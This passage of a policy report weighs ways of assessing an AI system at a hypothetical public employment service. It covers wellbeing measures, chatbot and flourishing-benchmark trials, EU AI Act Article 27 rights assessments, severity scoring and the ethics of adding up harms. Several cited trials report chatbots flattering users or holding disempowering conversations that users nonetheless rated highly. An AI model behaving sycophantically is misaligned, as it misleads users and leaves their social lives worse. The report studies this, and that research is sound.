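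The evidence on freedom outside work is weaker. Ronald Inglehart and colleagues found in *Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness* (2008) that happiness tended to rise most in countries where people's sense of free choice had grown. But the same people rated both their freedom and their happiness, and a good mood could raise both ratings.

These findings refute the claim that people adapt to every loss, but they don't show that people notice every loss. According to the Treasury guidance, people adapt least to situations that regularly draw their attention. Unemployment draws attention with every bill and every rejected application. A course that disappears from a menu doesn't, and the shop assistant who never knew about bookkeeping isn't aware of a loss to adapt to.

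Adaptation also creates an incentive to choose designs that make people resign themselves sooner, because these show a smaller loss in WELLBYs. The guidance rightly tells officials to consider how long an effect lasts. If jobseekers' satisfaction stayed 0.05 points lower for five years, the loss would be £3.25 billion before discounting, but it would be £650 million if their satisfaction recovered after one year because they had given up hope.

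### The IEEE standard and the chatbot trials

The best-known attempt to use such indices in AI is standard 7010 from IEEE, a professional association of engineers. The standard, *Recommended Practice for Assessing the Impact of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2020), builds on established wellbeing indices and consultation with the people affected. *IEEE 7010* (2020), an article introducing the standard, explains that developers should consider wellbeing throughout a system's life. The standard is still active, and IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* continues the work.

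The recommended practice is advisory. It would give the employment service a sensible procedure for choosing indicators with jobseekers and tracking them from the start. But researchers designed many of the established indices to compare regions or countries, and these can be too coarse to detect one AI system's effects on its users.

Trials of chatbots have mostly used narrower measures. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence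 on the chatbot and problematic use.

Participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, since everyone had a chatbot. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a later trial of a wellbeing app for students, found that loneliness fell over the semester even among students without the app, and only slightly faster among those with it.

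Fang and colleagues also found that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But they hadn't assigned anyone to heavy use, so people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to the chatbot more. The voice modes looked better than text among people who spent equal time on them, but voice users generally talked for longer, so holding time constant removes part of the effect of voice.

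Newer trials have better comparisons, and several suggest that momentary feelings are a poor guide to longer-term effects. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. Some used a version that behaved like a friend, and others a colder one. People initially found the friendly version 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. They also became sadder about parting from it, and their psychological and social health did not improve. People evidently adapt to pleasures as well as losses, so a satisfaction survey in the first week could overstate a system's benefits.

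*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed personal matters with a flattering AI felt better afterwards than those who used a neutral one. But they reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group). Their approval in the moment was misleading, as it was for the Claude users who rated disempowering conversations highly.

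In the 2026 trial most relevant to autonomy, Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, but their emotional state and general wellbeing didn't clearly change. Two weeks after the ban ended, they also reported more autonomy than the other group, by 0.18 standard deviations, on the questionnaire based on self-determination theory. If that result is real, a general wellbeing score did not detect a change in felt autonomy. But the result is only just significant after correction for multiple tests, and almost a third of the participants didn't answer the final survey.

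Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. So did Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) in *Tailored to you*, a five-day trial of personalised AI advice. Repeated surveys can detect somewhat smaller effects, as Zhao and colleagues' result on loneliness shows. But on a life satisfaction question with a standard deviation of 2, an effect of 0.3 standard deviations is 0.6 points, more than the effect of unemployment. Trials of this size can't rule out the fall of 0.05 points in the employment case, which is twelve times smaller and would take 144 times as many people to detect.

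The same caution applies to advice about careers. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 2,302 people in the UK, some of whom discussed their health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Three quarters of that group later reported following its advice, but their wellbeing did not improve. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial in which people reflected on their careers either with an AI or in a written journal. The AI group ended up less committed to their career plans. A wellbeing score can't show whether the AI had unsettled good plans or helped people see beyond plans they had never examined.

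### Benchmarks that grade models on flourishing

A benchmark tests the model's answers, so it needs no human participants and can produce results within days. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some questions have a correct answer. Several language models grade the answers to the rest, each instructed to act as an expert in one dimension. They also grade an answer on other dimensions it touches, so advice about money can lose points for its effect on character.

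*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) reports that 28 models scored between the high 40s and the high 80s on the original benchmark, and did better on factual matters than on questions of value. It then presents a version based on Christian beliefs, arguing that general benchmarks overlook religious reasoning. Similarly, a jobseeker who sees work as a calling and one who sees it as a way to pay the rent might disagree about which answer serves them best, and a more accurate grader wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

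*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests models in whole conversations of up to six turns. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user, and GPT-5.6 Luna decides whether the tested model showed a particular desired or harmful behaviour. Across 48,540 conversations, the ten tested models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7 percent of the relevant cases and avoided the harmful one in 53.1 percent. They did worse on agency and purpose, at 56.0 and 43.9 percent. One model lost credit for opening with a recommendation when a user was choosing between two jobs.

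Human experts reviewed some of the verdicts, and the majority agreed with the grader in 83.3 percent of cases. The disagreement could matter when two models score within a few points of each other. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 were also among the ten models tested, so one graded conversations in which it had taken part, and the other played the user in conversations with itself. The simulated users often pressed hard for a bad answer, so the failure rates don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. A benchmark of this kind can help a developer find a fault, but it doesn't measure anyone's life satisfaction, so an assessor can't convert its scores into WELLBYs.

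### Which losses the employment service would find

A wellbeing survey would be good at measuring what caseworkers lose when they lose their jobs. If 1,500 of the 5,000 caseworkers under design A were still out of work, they would lose 1,500 × 0.46 = 690 WELLBYs a year, worth about £9 million, in addition to their pay. The survey would measure other losses less reliably.

| Loss | Would life satisfaction show it? |
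|---|---|
| **A caseworker can't find another job** | Yes, and the effect should last |
| **A caseworker keeps the job but loses control over how to do it** | Probably, though the size is uncertain |
| **An official or an AI humiliates a jobseeker once** | Only if it affects how the jobseeker sees life as a whole |
| **The welder gives up hope of welding again** | Perhaps at first, then less and less |
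| **The shop assistant never learns about the bookkeeping course** | No |
| **A proud caseworker's reviews make no difference** | No, and a flourishing scale might give a high score |
| **Officials stop examining the decisions they sign** | No, unless people find out or receive worse decisions |

The survey misses the last three because it records how people see their lives, and these people either don't know what has happened or don't mind. A larger sample wouldn't fix this. The survey also leaves out anyone who isn't there to answer, such as the young people who would have become caseworkers.

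The total can hide even losses that people feel. If design A got 100,000 more jobseekers into work for a year, the gain would be about 46,000 WELLBYs, almost enough to offset a loss of 50,000 from giving jobseekers no say. Average wellbeing would barely change, but the service could keep most of the gain and avoid much of the loss by letting the AI find vacancies and letting jobseekers refuse them.

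The service can at least find out how much of people's satisfaction depends on not knowing what they have lost. It could tell a random half of the jobseekers in a survey which courses it used to offer and which decisions they could once challenge, then ask all of them how satisfied they are with the service. If the informed half gave clearly lower ratings, the service would know that the other half's ratings did not reflect a loss.

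## Human rights impact assessment and the scoring of severity

A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) identifies which rights an activity may harm, how severely and for whom. It can record harms that a wellbeing survey would miss, such as when a jobseeker loses the right to challenge a decision but doesn't notice or mind. The list of rights comes from treaties and laws, so the assessor doesn't have to decide alone what matters.

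### Scale, scope and irremediability

The method goes back to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the political scientist John Ruggie drafted and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They expect companies to find out how their activities may harm people's rights, and to act on what they find. Under Principle 14, severity depends on:

- **Scale:** how grave the harm is.
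- **Scope:** how many people suffer it.
- **Irremediable character:** how far it is impossible to put people back in a situation at least as good as before.

A harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone. A single killing has a scope of one, but it is as grave as a harm can be and nobody can undo it. The vocabulary is confusing because many later writers use "scale" to mean the number of people affected.

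The UN human rights office's 2012 guide to the Principles treats severity as the predominant factor, rather than multiplying it by likelihood as an engineer would. Under Principle 24, a company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe ones and those that delay would make irremediable. One justification for putting severity first is that the risk falls on someone other than the company. A company may reasonably accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing its own money because it also keeps the profits, but a tenant who might lose their home because of the company's software gets no share of those profits.

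Malgieri and Santos (2025) give a more practical reason in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*. Assessors have to know what the harm is before they can estimate its likelihood, and they already have better methods for estimating likelihood than for judging severity.

Taken literally, putting severity first would mean dealing with a remote chance of one death before the near-certain humiliation of 100,000 people. The Principles soften this by still requiring companies to deal with the remaining harms and by counting the number of people affected as part of severity. But they don't specify how many humiliated people would make a harm as severe as one death.

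### Facebook in Myanmar

In November 2018 Facebook published an assessment of its role in Myanmar, written by the consultancy BSR. The year before, the army had driven about 700,000 Rohingya, members of a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. People had used Facebook to spread hatred against them. BSR's staff visited the country twice and spoke to about 60 people, including some whose rights were at risk.

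BSR concluded that Facebook had not done enough before 2018 to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. It also found that Facebook was valuable to many people in Myanmar as a place to find news and speak freely, so both acting and failing to act could harm rights. BSR recommended that Facebook enforce its content rules more strictly, preserve evidence of atrocities, prepare for the 2020 election and adopt a company-wide human rights policy.

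Facebook accepted that it should do more. It said it had hired 99 content reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages and had found 63 percent of the hate speech it acted on there before any user reported it, up from 13 percent in late 2017. It adopted a human rights policy in 2021.

The 63 percent figure is a weak proxy for safety, because it leaves out all the hate speech that Facebook never acted on. A company could reach 100 percent by ignoring every report from users. It is also unclear how much difference the assessment made. UN investigators and journalists had been criticising Facebook for months, and it began hiring reviewers before BSR had finished. The human rights policy is easier to trace to BSR's advice, but it took more than two years. The assessment came too late for the people who had already died, which is a strong argument for assessing a system before anyone uses it.

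### Article 27 and its new date

The EU's AI Act requires such an advance assessment, which it calls a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Under Article 27, public bodies and private providers of public services must complete one before they first use most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and public benefits. Organisations that use AI to score people's credit or to set prices for life and health insurance must also complete one. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. A private company that doesn't provide public services can use AI to choose its staff without completing one, even though the system counts as high-risk.

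The assessment must describe:

1. how the organisation will use the system;
2. for how long and how often;
3. which groups of people it is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to those groups;
5. how humans will oversee the system;
6. what the organisation will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The organisation must send the results to a national supervisory authority and update the assessment when circumstances change. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the system's supplier, although the supplier may have had no contact with jobseekers.

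Article 27 contains no scale for severity. It does not set how severe a risk must be before the organisation has to abandon the system, and it does not require anyone to consult the people affected. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with the duty. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The reasons given in the regulation's preamble are delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, the European Commission wanted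 the start date to depend on whether standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council insisted on a fixed date.

Public authorities have longer to comply, until 2 August 2030, if a system is already in use before December 2027 and its design doesn't change significantly. A public employment service that launched design A in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before it had to assess the system's effects on people's rights.

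The amended Article 27 also lets organisations refer to their data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, instead of answering the same question twice. The EU's AI Office must produce a questionnaire for organisations to fill in. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines with a template among the Commission's plans for 2026.

### HUDERIA and shared institutions

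The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that has 46 member states and is separate from the EU, adopted its own method, HUDERIA, in November 2024. It covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It supports the Council's treaty on AI, but governments don't have to use it.

An assessor who follows HUDERIA first analyses the system's context to decide how much further assessment the system needs. They then consult the people it may affect, assess the risks, and plan how to prevent or repair the harm. They repeat the work as the system or its surroundings change. They judge each risk by the gravity of the harm, the number of people affected, the harm's reversibility and its probability. The first three are the UN's criteria for severity.

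HUDERIA makes consultation a separate step, whereas Article 27 doesn't mention it. HUDERIA is also better suited to finding damage to shared institutions. If officials stop examining the decisions they sign, an assessor who takes each right in turn may find no individual victim, but one who has to ask about the rule of law has an obvious place to record the problem. HUDERIA has no unit for measuring that damage, however, so the assessor will record a description and a rating.

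### What organisations assess in practice

*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), shows that most organisations are far from doing any of this. The agency's researchers interviewed independent experts and people who develop, sell or use AI. They held 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*.

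None of the developers or users assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also looked for discrimination. One organisation using AI to find information for asylum cases called it an "unspoken premise" that the system didn't compromise the right to asylum. A supplier had written no internal guidelines on rights because too few customers had asked about them.

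People tended to overlook the right most closely connected with their own field. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, nobody in employment mentioned the freedom to choose an occupation and engage in work, and nobody in public benefits mentioned the right to social security. They did notice bias. For example, one person said that AI recommended transport jobs more often to men and healthcare jobs more often to women. But a system that treated men and women alike could still leave all of them with no choice of occupation, and a bias test wouldn't detect that harm.

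The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before Article 27 applied or any template existed, so they can't show how organisations will behave once they have to comply. The sample is also small, but the findings are still a reason to worry about the new permission to reuse data protection assessments. Organisations already know how to write those, and may fill the rest of the questionnaire with whatever material they have.

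### Interference by degrees

A court decides whether someone violated a right, and a yes-or-no answer is little help to an assessor who has to say which of ten risks is worst. Risk managers can rank harms by the damage they do, but they tend to count only money and health, so they miss violations that affect neither.

Malgieri and Santos propose measuring *interference* with a right, which comes in degrees. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life. Filming them in the crowd is worse, filming them through their living-room window is worse still, and filming them on the toilet is among the worst interferences. At some point along this range, a court will find a violation. The EU's Court of Justice lent support to the idea in a 2020 case on retaining communications data, when it referred to "measuring the seriousness of the interference".

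Their framework has three groups of parameters:

| Group | What the assessor considers | Example for design A |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | How seriously the law treats the breach, how long it lasts, how far it reaches, whether it is reversible, how many rules it breaks | Does the law require special care towards people who depend on benefits? |
| **Subjective** | How serious it seems to society, to the groups affected and to individuals | Do disabled jobseekers see it differently from others? |
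| **Consequences** | Lost money, time, health and opportunities, the number of people affected, whether they can recover | How many people lose a year on the wrong course? |

The assessor rates each parameter low, medium or high, but doesn't calculate a total. Malgieri and Santos insist that a person must judge the interference as a whole, because the parameters affect one another. For example, a company that doesn't tell users they can withdraw their consent breaches at least four provisions of EU data protection law, but all four exist for the same reason, so the breach isn't four times as bad as breaking one.

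This list is more thorough than the UN's, and asking how people perceive an interference is especially useful for dignity. But perceptions alone can't determine how severe an interference is. Malgieri and Santos quote guidance from the Danish Institute for Human Rights about a user who trusts a platform's promise to make data anonymous. If the method is flawed, the user's privacy is harmed even though they feel safe.

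The framework is weaker on autonomy because it starts from breaches of existing legal rules. If the law gives the shop assistant no right to a bookkeeping course, the service breaks no rule by dropping it, and the loss of freedom may never enter the assessment. Malgieri and Santos suggest that society's view of an interference can help where no legislation applies, but society is unlikely to have a view about a course that is dropped without publicity.

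They also leave out the wrongdoer's intentions, which they consider relevant to fines but not to severity. This seems right for a data leak but is doubtful for harms to dignity, since a caseworker who mocks a jobseeker on purpose wrongs them in a way that a colleague who makes a clumsy remark doesn't.

Two careful assessors could also agree on every rating and still disagree about the overall assessment. Malgieri and Santos give no evidence of how often this would happen. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, proposes a template with fewer elements. As Malgieri and Santos describe it, severity in this template combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to overcome it. Fewer elements leave less room for disagreement, but experts still have to judge each one.

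### A formula for severity

Other methods reduce disagreement by calculating the result. In 2013 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, proposed a formula for the severity of a personal data breach:

severity = type of data × ease of identification + circumstances

The type of data is scored from 1 for simple facts, such as an address, to 4 for sensitive ones, such as an illness. Ease of identification is scored from 0.25 to 1. Circumstances can add to the result, for example 0.5 if an unknown number of people may have seen the data and 0.5 if somebody acted maliciously. A result from 2 to below 3 is medium, and one from 3 to below 4 is high.

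Suppose an official accidentally posts jobseekers' medical notes online, and identifying the people in them takes some effort (0.5). The severity is 4 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5, or medium. If the official posts the same notes out of spite, the severity rises to 3.0, or high. Malgieri and Santos would rate the two breaches equally, because the jobseekers suffer the same exposure.

The formula has advantages over an overall judgment. Two officials who agree on the facts will get the same score, and an outsider can see what produced it and challenge it. But nobody has shown that revealing an illness is four times as serious as revealing an address. The number of people affected also doesn't change the score. ENISA asks assessors only to flag breaches that affect more than 100 people, so a leak about 200 jobseekers and one about a million could get the same score and the same flag.

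### Why multiplying ranks fails

Most risk matrices use a simpler method, in which the assessor ranks severity and likelihood from 1 to 4 and multiplies the ranks. Krisper's example of the two fuel leaks, where the true quantities are known, showed that this can give the wrong answer. Harms to rights usually have no true quantity to check against, but the method still fails because the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

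Suppose that under design A the AI might wrongly stop someone's benefits, so that they lose their home (harm X). It might also offer someone courses and vacancies in only one occupation (harm Y).

| | Severity | Likelihood | Product | Product with severity relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm X** | 4 | 1 | 4 | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| **Harm Y** | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

Harm Y ranks higher, by 6 to 4. But the severity numbers express only an order, so the assessor could just as well number the four levels 1, 2, 4 and 8. Harm X would then rank higher, by 8 to 6, although nothing about the jobseekers or the AI has changed. Adding the ranks doesn't solve the problem, because the two harms tie at 5 with the original numbers but X leads by 9 to 5 with the new ones.

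The choice of numerical labels does not affect how most pairs of cells rank. A grid with four levels of severity and four of likelihood has 16 cells, and so 120 pairs of different cells. In 84 of these pairs, one harm is at least as severe and at least as likely as the other, so it ranks higher under any positive labels that keep their order. The ranking depends on the labels only in the other 36 pairs, where one harm is more severe and the other more likely.

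For those 36, the assessor can follow the UN and put the more severe harm first. This uses only the order of the levels, so relabelling them can't change the result. But the boundaries between levels then matter a lot, because moving a harm from level 2 to level 3 puts it ahead of every harm left at level 2, however likely those harms are.

A better solution is to replace the likelihood ranks with estimated frequencies and describe severity in words. The service might estimate that harm X will happen to 200 jobseekers a year and harm Y to 30,000. Those figures, with a description of each harm, give the minister more information than scores of "4" and "6". The minister can then see that the decision still requires weighing 200 grave harms against 30,000 moderate ones.

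An ordinal scale can also trigger an action. The service could require a human decision for any harm at the top level of severity, however rare. This rule needs a clear description of the top level, but no arithmetic.

### Assessing design A

Article 27 would cover design A, because the employment service is a public body and the AI Act lists systems that decide on public benefits as high-risk. The service should start by identifying who may be harmed and talking to them. Article 27 doesn't require this, but under UN Principle 18, companies such as the AI's supplier should hold "meaningful consultation with potentially affected groups". The service can use ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, which sets out five phases tailored to public authorities.

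A survey of current jobseekers would mostly reach people still in the system. The service also needs to hear from people who have lost their benefits, disabled people, people who read the national language poorly, and people without reliable internet access. Legal advice centres can describe the mistakes that jobseekers don't recognise as mistakes. The 5,000 caseworkers and their union should take part too, because the caseworkers may lose their jobs and they know which facts never make it into a file. Before asking anyone for an opinion, the service should explain what design A would remove, such as the chance to speak to a person.

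The resulting assessment might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Possible harm | Right | Gravity | People | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The AI wrongly stops benefits, and the jobseeker loses their home** | Social assistance | Very high | 200 a year | Back payments rarely restore the home |
| **The AI offers work in only one occupation** | Freedom to choose an occupation | Moderate | 30,000 a year | Usually, if the jobseeker can switch early |
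| **No human hears the jobseeker** | Good administration, effective remedy, perhaps dignity | Disputed | 1,000,000 a year | Only for later decisions |
| **Caseworkers lose their jobs** | Right to engage in work, though not to keep a particular job | High | 5,000 once | Partly, with help to find other work |

The assessor should also check whether several harms affect the same people. In an example from the Danish Institute that Malgieri and Santos cite, three harms each affect five people out of 100, which looks mild. But if the five are always women who campaign for human rights, they may be the targets of persecution.

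The table covers the report's three kinds of loss unevenly. Dignity is covered most firmly, since the first article of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects it. Autonomy is divided among private life, freedom of thought and the choice of an occupation, so an AI that talks people out of their own values without breaking any rule could fall under none of them. Meaningful work is hardly covered. The Charter gives workers a right to conditions that respect their health, safety and dignity, but not to a job with a purpose. If design B turned caseworkers' reviews into an empty formality, the loss of purpose would not in itself violate their Charter rights.

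The service can then use the table to change the design. The first priority is the harm to the 200 people a year who may lose their homes, and the simplest remedy is not to let the AI stop benefits. Letting jobseekers refuse the first course they are offered would deal with much of the harm in the second row.

For the third row, the service could offer a human hearing to anyone who asks. If 5 percent of jobseekers asked and each hearing took two hours with preparation, the service would need 100,000 hours a year, or about 57 full-time caseworkers at 1,750 hours each. At $50,000 per caseworker, this would cost about $2.9 million, a little over 1 percent of the $250 million that design A saves. The remedy would be much less effective if people were afraid to ask, so the service would have to check who used it.

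A rights assessment is less useful to a finance ministry that wants to know whether the remaining saving is worth the remaining harm. Under the UN Principles, a company can't make up for violating some people's rights by doing good elsewhere. EU law, however, allows governments to limit most rights when this is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. That test involves weighing the saving against the interference with rights, but it doesn't quantify either.

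### Do assessments change anything?

Critics argue that organisations will treat the assessment as a form to complete after they have decided. FRA's interviews partly support this. One organisation in the employment field had tested its AI for bias by gender and age. The tests made people more aware of the problem but led to no new processes, measures or policies. Riehle, summarising the agency's report for eucrim, a European law journal, notes that self-assessments are often insufficient because organisations lack knowledge and may do only the minimum.

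Organisations can also avoid the form. New York City has required employers since 2023 to commission a bias audit of certain hiring software and publish the results. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for these audits at 391 employers and found 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because employers have discretion over whether their software falls under it. Suppliers can likewise avoid the AI Act's high-risk category by arguing that their systems don't belong in it, and people FRA interviewed about the same system sometimes disagreed about how to classify it.

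Some evidence suggests that assessment can be more than paperwork. A user of an AI that assesses children's reading realised that it might underrate children who speak another language at home, and asked the supplier to adjust the texts. Several people told FRA that the AI Act helps suppliers to assess risks and build better systems. An expert who carries out assessments said many clients ask for checks the law doesn't require, although someone who sells assessments has an interest in saying so. Facebook's changes in Myanmar also went beyond paperwork, though it is unclear how much credit BSR deserves for them.

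These examples don't show how often an assessment improves a system. Measuring that would require comparing similar organisations that did and did not carry out an assessment, which the gradual introduction of Article 27 might make possible. Meanwhile, it is reasonable to expect box-ticking where an organisation assesses itself and nobody else reads the result. Facebook hired outsiders, published their criticism and was under intense public pressure, so its experience is weak evidence for what will happen when an employment service emails a questionnaire to a regulator.

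The service can at least test its own assessors, much as it can test caseworkers with faulty drafts. Before they assess design A, it could give them descriptions of ten invented systems, three of which contain a grave flaw, such as stopping benefits before the recipient can appeal. If they miss two of the three, the service has little reason to trust a clean report on design A. The service should also keep a dated list of every change the assessment prompted and every recommendation managers rejected, with their reasons, and publish it before launch.

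## Comparing and adding unlike losses

The rights assessment of design A left the minister to weigh lost homes, lost jobs and narrower choices against a saving of $250 million. No single unit measures all of these. People often call such things "incommensurable", a word with several meanings, some of which still allow comparison.

### Three meanings of "incommensurable"

Philosophers use the word for what Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls a "jumble of loosely related ideas". Three of them matter here:

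- **No common unit.** Someone can be sure that oatmeal is a better breakfast than cereal without being able to say how much better, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*.
- **No ranking.** Neither of two options is better, and they aren't equally good either.
- **One value always outranks another.** The philosopher James Griffin called this "trumping". Any amount of one value, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other.

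Someone who says that dignity can't be traded for savings may mean any of these. If there is only no common unit, the minister can still judge that B is better than A. If there is no ranking, more evidence may not help. If dignity always outranks savings, ranking the designs is easy, but the service would have to spend its whole budget if doing so spared one jobseeker a rude letter. Griffin also described a weaker relation, in which *enough* of one value outranks any amount of another. This relation is more plausible for dignity, because the service could insist on a fair hearing for everyone without having to spend whatever it takes to perfect its letters.

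Refusing to put a price on something doesn't show that it is worth more than money. Joseph Raz discussed people who feel indignant when someone offers them money to leave their spouse for a month. He denied that companionship is worth more than money, because that would mean anyone who gave up companionship for money was acting against reason. He thought that people who would treat the two as exchangeable aren't capable of that kind of companionship. An official who offers jobseekers $50 for permission to insult them offends for a similar reason.

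### When a small improvement settles nothing

Raz also argued that some options can't be ranked. Suppose a person could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equal, any small improvement to one would make it better than the other. But a slightly better legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one, so the original careers weren't equal.

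The minister could try this test on designs B and C. Suppose neither seems better. If making B $10,000 a year cheaper doesn't make the choice any easier, the two designs weren't equal.

Someone who can't rank two careers may simply not know which is better. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) responds to this objection with an example that ignorance is unlikely to explain. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds that neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea tastes better than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. The drinker has nothing left to find out, because they are the authority on what tastes better to them. The minister, however, may well lack evidence about B and C, so an assessor should look for missing facts before deciding that two designs can't be ranked.

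Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. Chang argues that they may instead be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. But Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. A series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last in one respect, could lead from the bad sculptor up to Michelangelo. Chang finds it hard to believe that one such small step could make the sculptors no longer comparable with Mozart. If no step does, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable.

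This resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap, but removing grains one by one eventually leaves a single grain. Critics such as John Broome therefore think "better" is merely vague in these cases, as "heap" is. Chang disagrees, and the dispute is unresolved. It matters because Chang thinks a choice between two options can be justified only if they are comparable. If B and C are on a par, the minister can reasonably choose either, but shouldn't claim the evidence required that choice.

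### Can a million small losses outweigh a death?

The jobseekers' million small losses have the same QALY total as the 25 deaths. Whether they are as bad depends on whether small losses to many people can add up to something as bad as a large loss to one person.

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends adding unlike losses with a chain of comparisons. Enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on up to some number of severe mutilations that is worse than one death. If every link holds, and "worse than" carries over from link to link, then some number of headaches is worse than a death. Dorsey (2009), in *Headaches, Lives and Value*, defends the view that no number of headaches can outweigh the loss of a good life. Anyone who holds this view has to say which link in Norcross's chain fails. If it is the last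 one, from mutilations to death, then one death is worse than the mutilation of everyone else alive.

Norcross also thinks most people already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would probably save many American lives, but few people think the government is obliged to impose one, although the main benefit of driving faster is convenience. One could object that drivers accept the risk for the convenience. Norcross answers that the victims include children, pedestrians and people who breathe the exhaust.

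A later argument, in *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998), starts from risk. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five of them would die. It is also better for the five million to run that risk than for each to have a headache all day. It seems to follow that one death is better than five million such headaches. A critic can again reply that a trade people may make within their own lives doesn't entitle them to impose a death on somebody else.

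*Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) presents an argument by Derek Parfit. Suppose a community of a million people can give either one member an extra year of life or every member an extra minute. Helping the one person seems right. But if the community made that choice once for each member, everyone would gain a year and miss out on a million minutes, or almost two years. In the comments, a reader objects that making a choice a million times can be wrong even if making it once is not, just as fifty doses of a painkiller are harmful although one is harmless. The post's author answers that each dose makes the next more dangerous, whereas each of Parfit's choices has the same effect however many others there are.

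Parfit's argument is most relevant where the same people lose repeatedly. A jobseeker who loses 0.001 QALYs to an AI system at the employment service may lose as much to other systems at the tax office, the bank and the clinic. A thousand such losses add up to one year of healthy life. Even people who refuse to add losses across different lives can add them within one life, so an assessor should add up each person's losses before calling any of them slight.

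### Jones in the transmitter room

The best-known case against adding up different people's losses comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In Scanlon's example, electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match that will last another hour. His injury won't get worse if the rescuers wait. Scanlon thought they should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubted that most people would agree.

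Scanlon's reason was that a moral principle has to be justifiable to each person separately. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing 15 minutes of football. The viewers can't combine their objections, because no single person suffers the combined loss.

This rule is problematic when the harms are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives John Taurek's example of a lifeguard who can save either five swimmers on one rock or one swimmer on another. Each swimmer has the same objection to being left to drown, so the rule seems to imply that the lifeguard should toss a coin. Scanlon suggested that the objections of one person on each rock cancel out and that the remaining four swimmers break the tie. But Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, points out that a lottery giving the larger group better odds would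 also take every swimmer into account. Zhang also quotes Scanlon's later admission that this was the least satisfactory part of his book.

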